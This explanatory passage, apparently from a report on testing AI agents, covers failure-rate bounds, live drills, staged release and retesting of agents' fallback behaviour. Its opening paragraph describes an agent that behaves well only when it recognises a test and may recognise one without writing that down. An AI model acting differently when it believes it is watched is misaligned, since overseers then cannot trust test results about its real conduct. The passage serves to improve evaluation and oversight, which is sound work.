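If an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, those trials say nothing about how it behaves otherwise. Let r be the share of trials it recognises. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate in real emergencies is then about

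3/((1 − r)·n)

With 300 trials and r at 0.8, only 60 trials are informative, and the bound rises from 1 to 5 percent. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the agent's written reasoning, but this gives only a minimum for r, since an agent may recognise a test without writing that down. In ToolMaze, Sonnet 4.6's average success rate with faults rose from 22 to 42 percent with the warning. This suggests that expecting trouble can greatly improve an agent's performance, although the recovery advice that came with the warning may explain part of the gain.

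### Drills and staged release

A drill starts the fallback on the live system while people are ready to step in. The company might switch off its main scanner for an hour on a quiet morning without telling the agent. The agent then works with real files, delays and colleagues, so it has few clues that this is a test. If the agent fails more often in drills than in simulations of the same fault, the simulations are too easy or the agent can tell they are simulations.

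Drills can do damage, because a fallback that fails 1 percent of the time will fail about three times in 300 drills. Engineers should therefore use simulations first to find the common failures, and then hold drills where a failure would do little harm. They could plant files that look confidential but contain nothing secret, or test a drone's return function over an empty field.

Sending one report in a hundred to the second scanner is a milder drill. At 1,000 reports a day, the scanner gets 300 uses in a month, which would otherwise take eight years. But this tests only the scanner. The agent never sees an error, so the company does not learn whether the agent would wait, switch scanners or upload the file unscanned.

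Staged release limits the harm from a new fallback by giving it to a small part of the fleet first. It produces little evidence by itself about whether the fallback works, because the fallback rarely starts. If a company tries a new version on 1 percent of 100,000 daily tasks, and one task in 10,000 triggers the fallback, the new version will start about once every ten days. Drills within that 1 percent would provide evidence much sooner.

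A small first stage also can't show what happens when the whole fleet enters fallback at once. To test this, a robotaxi company could send its remote staff a thousand simulated requests within a few minutes and measure how long the most urgent ones wait.

Each change to the model, tools or instructions makes earlier successes less relevant, so the company should repeat the tests after every major change. *AgentCheck* (2026) lets developers replay a fault on their own agent after a repair and confirm that the failure is gone. Some of the scenarios should be new each time, because an agent that engineers keep repairing until it passes the same 300 tests may still fail in situations those tests don't cover.
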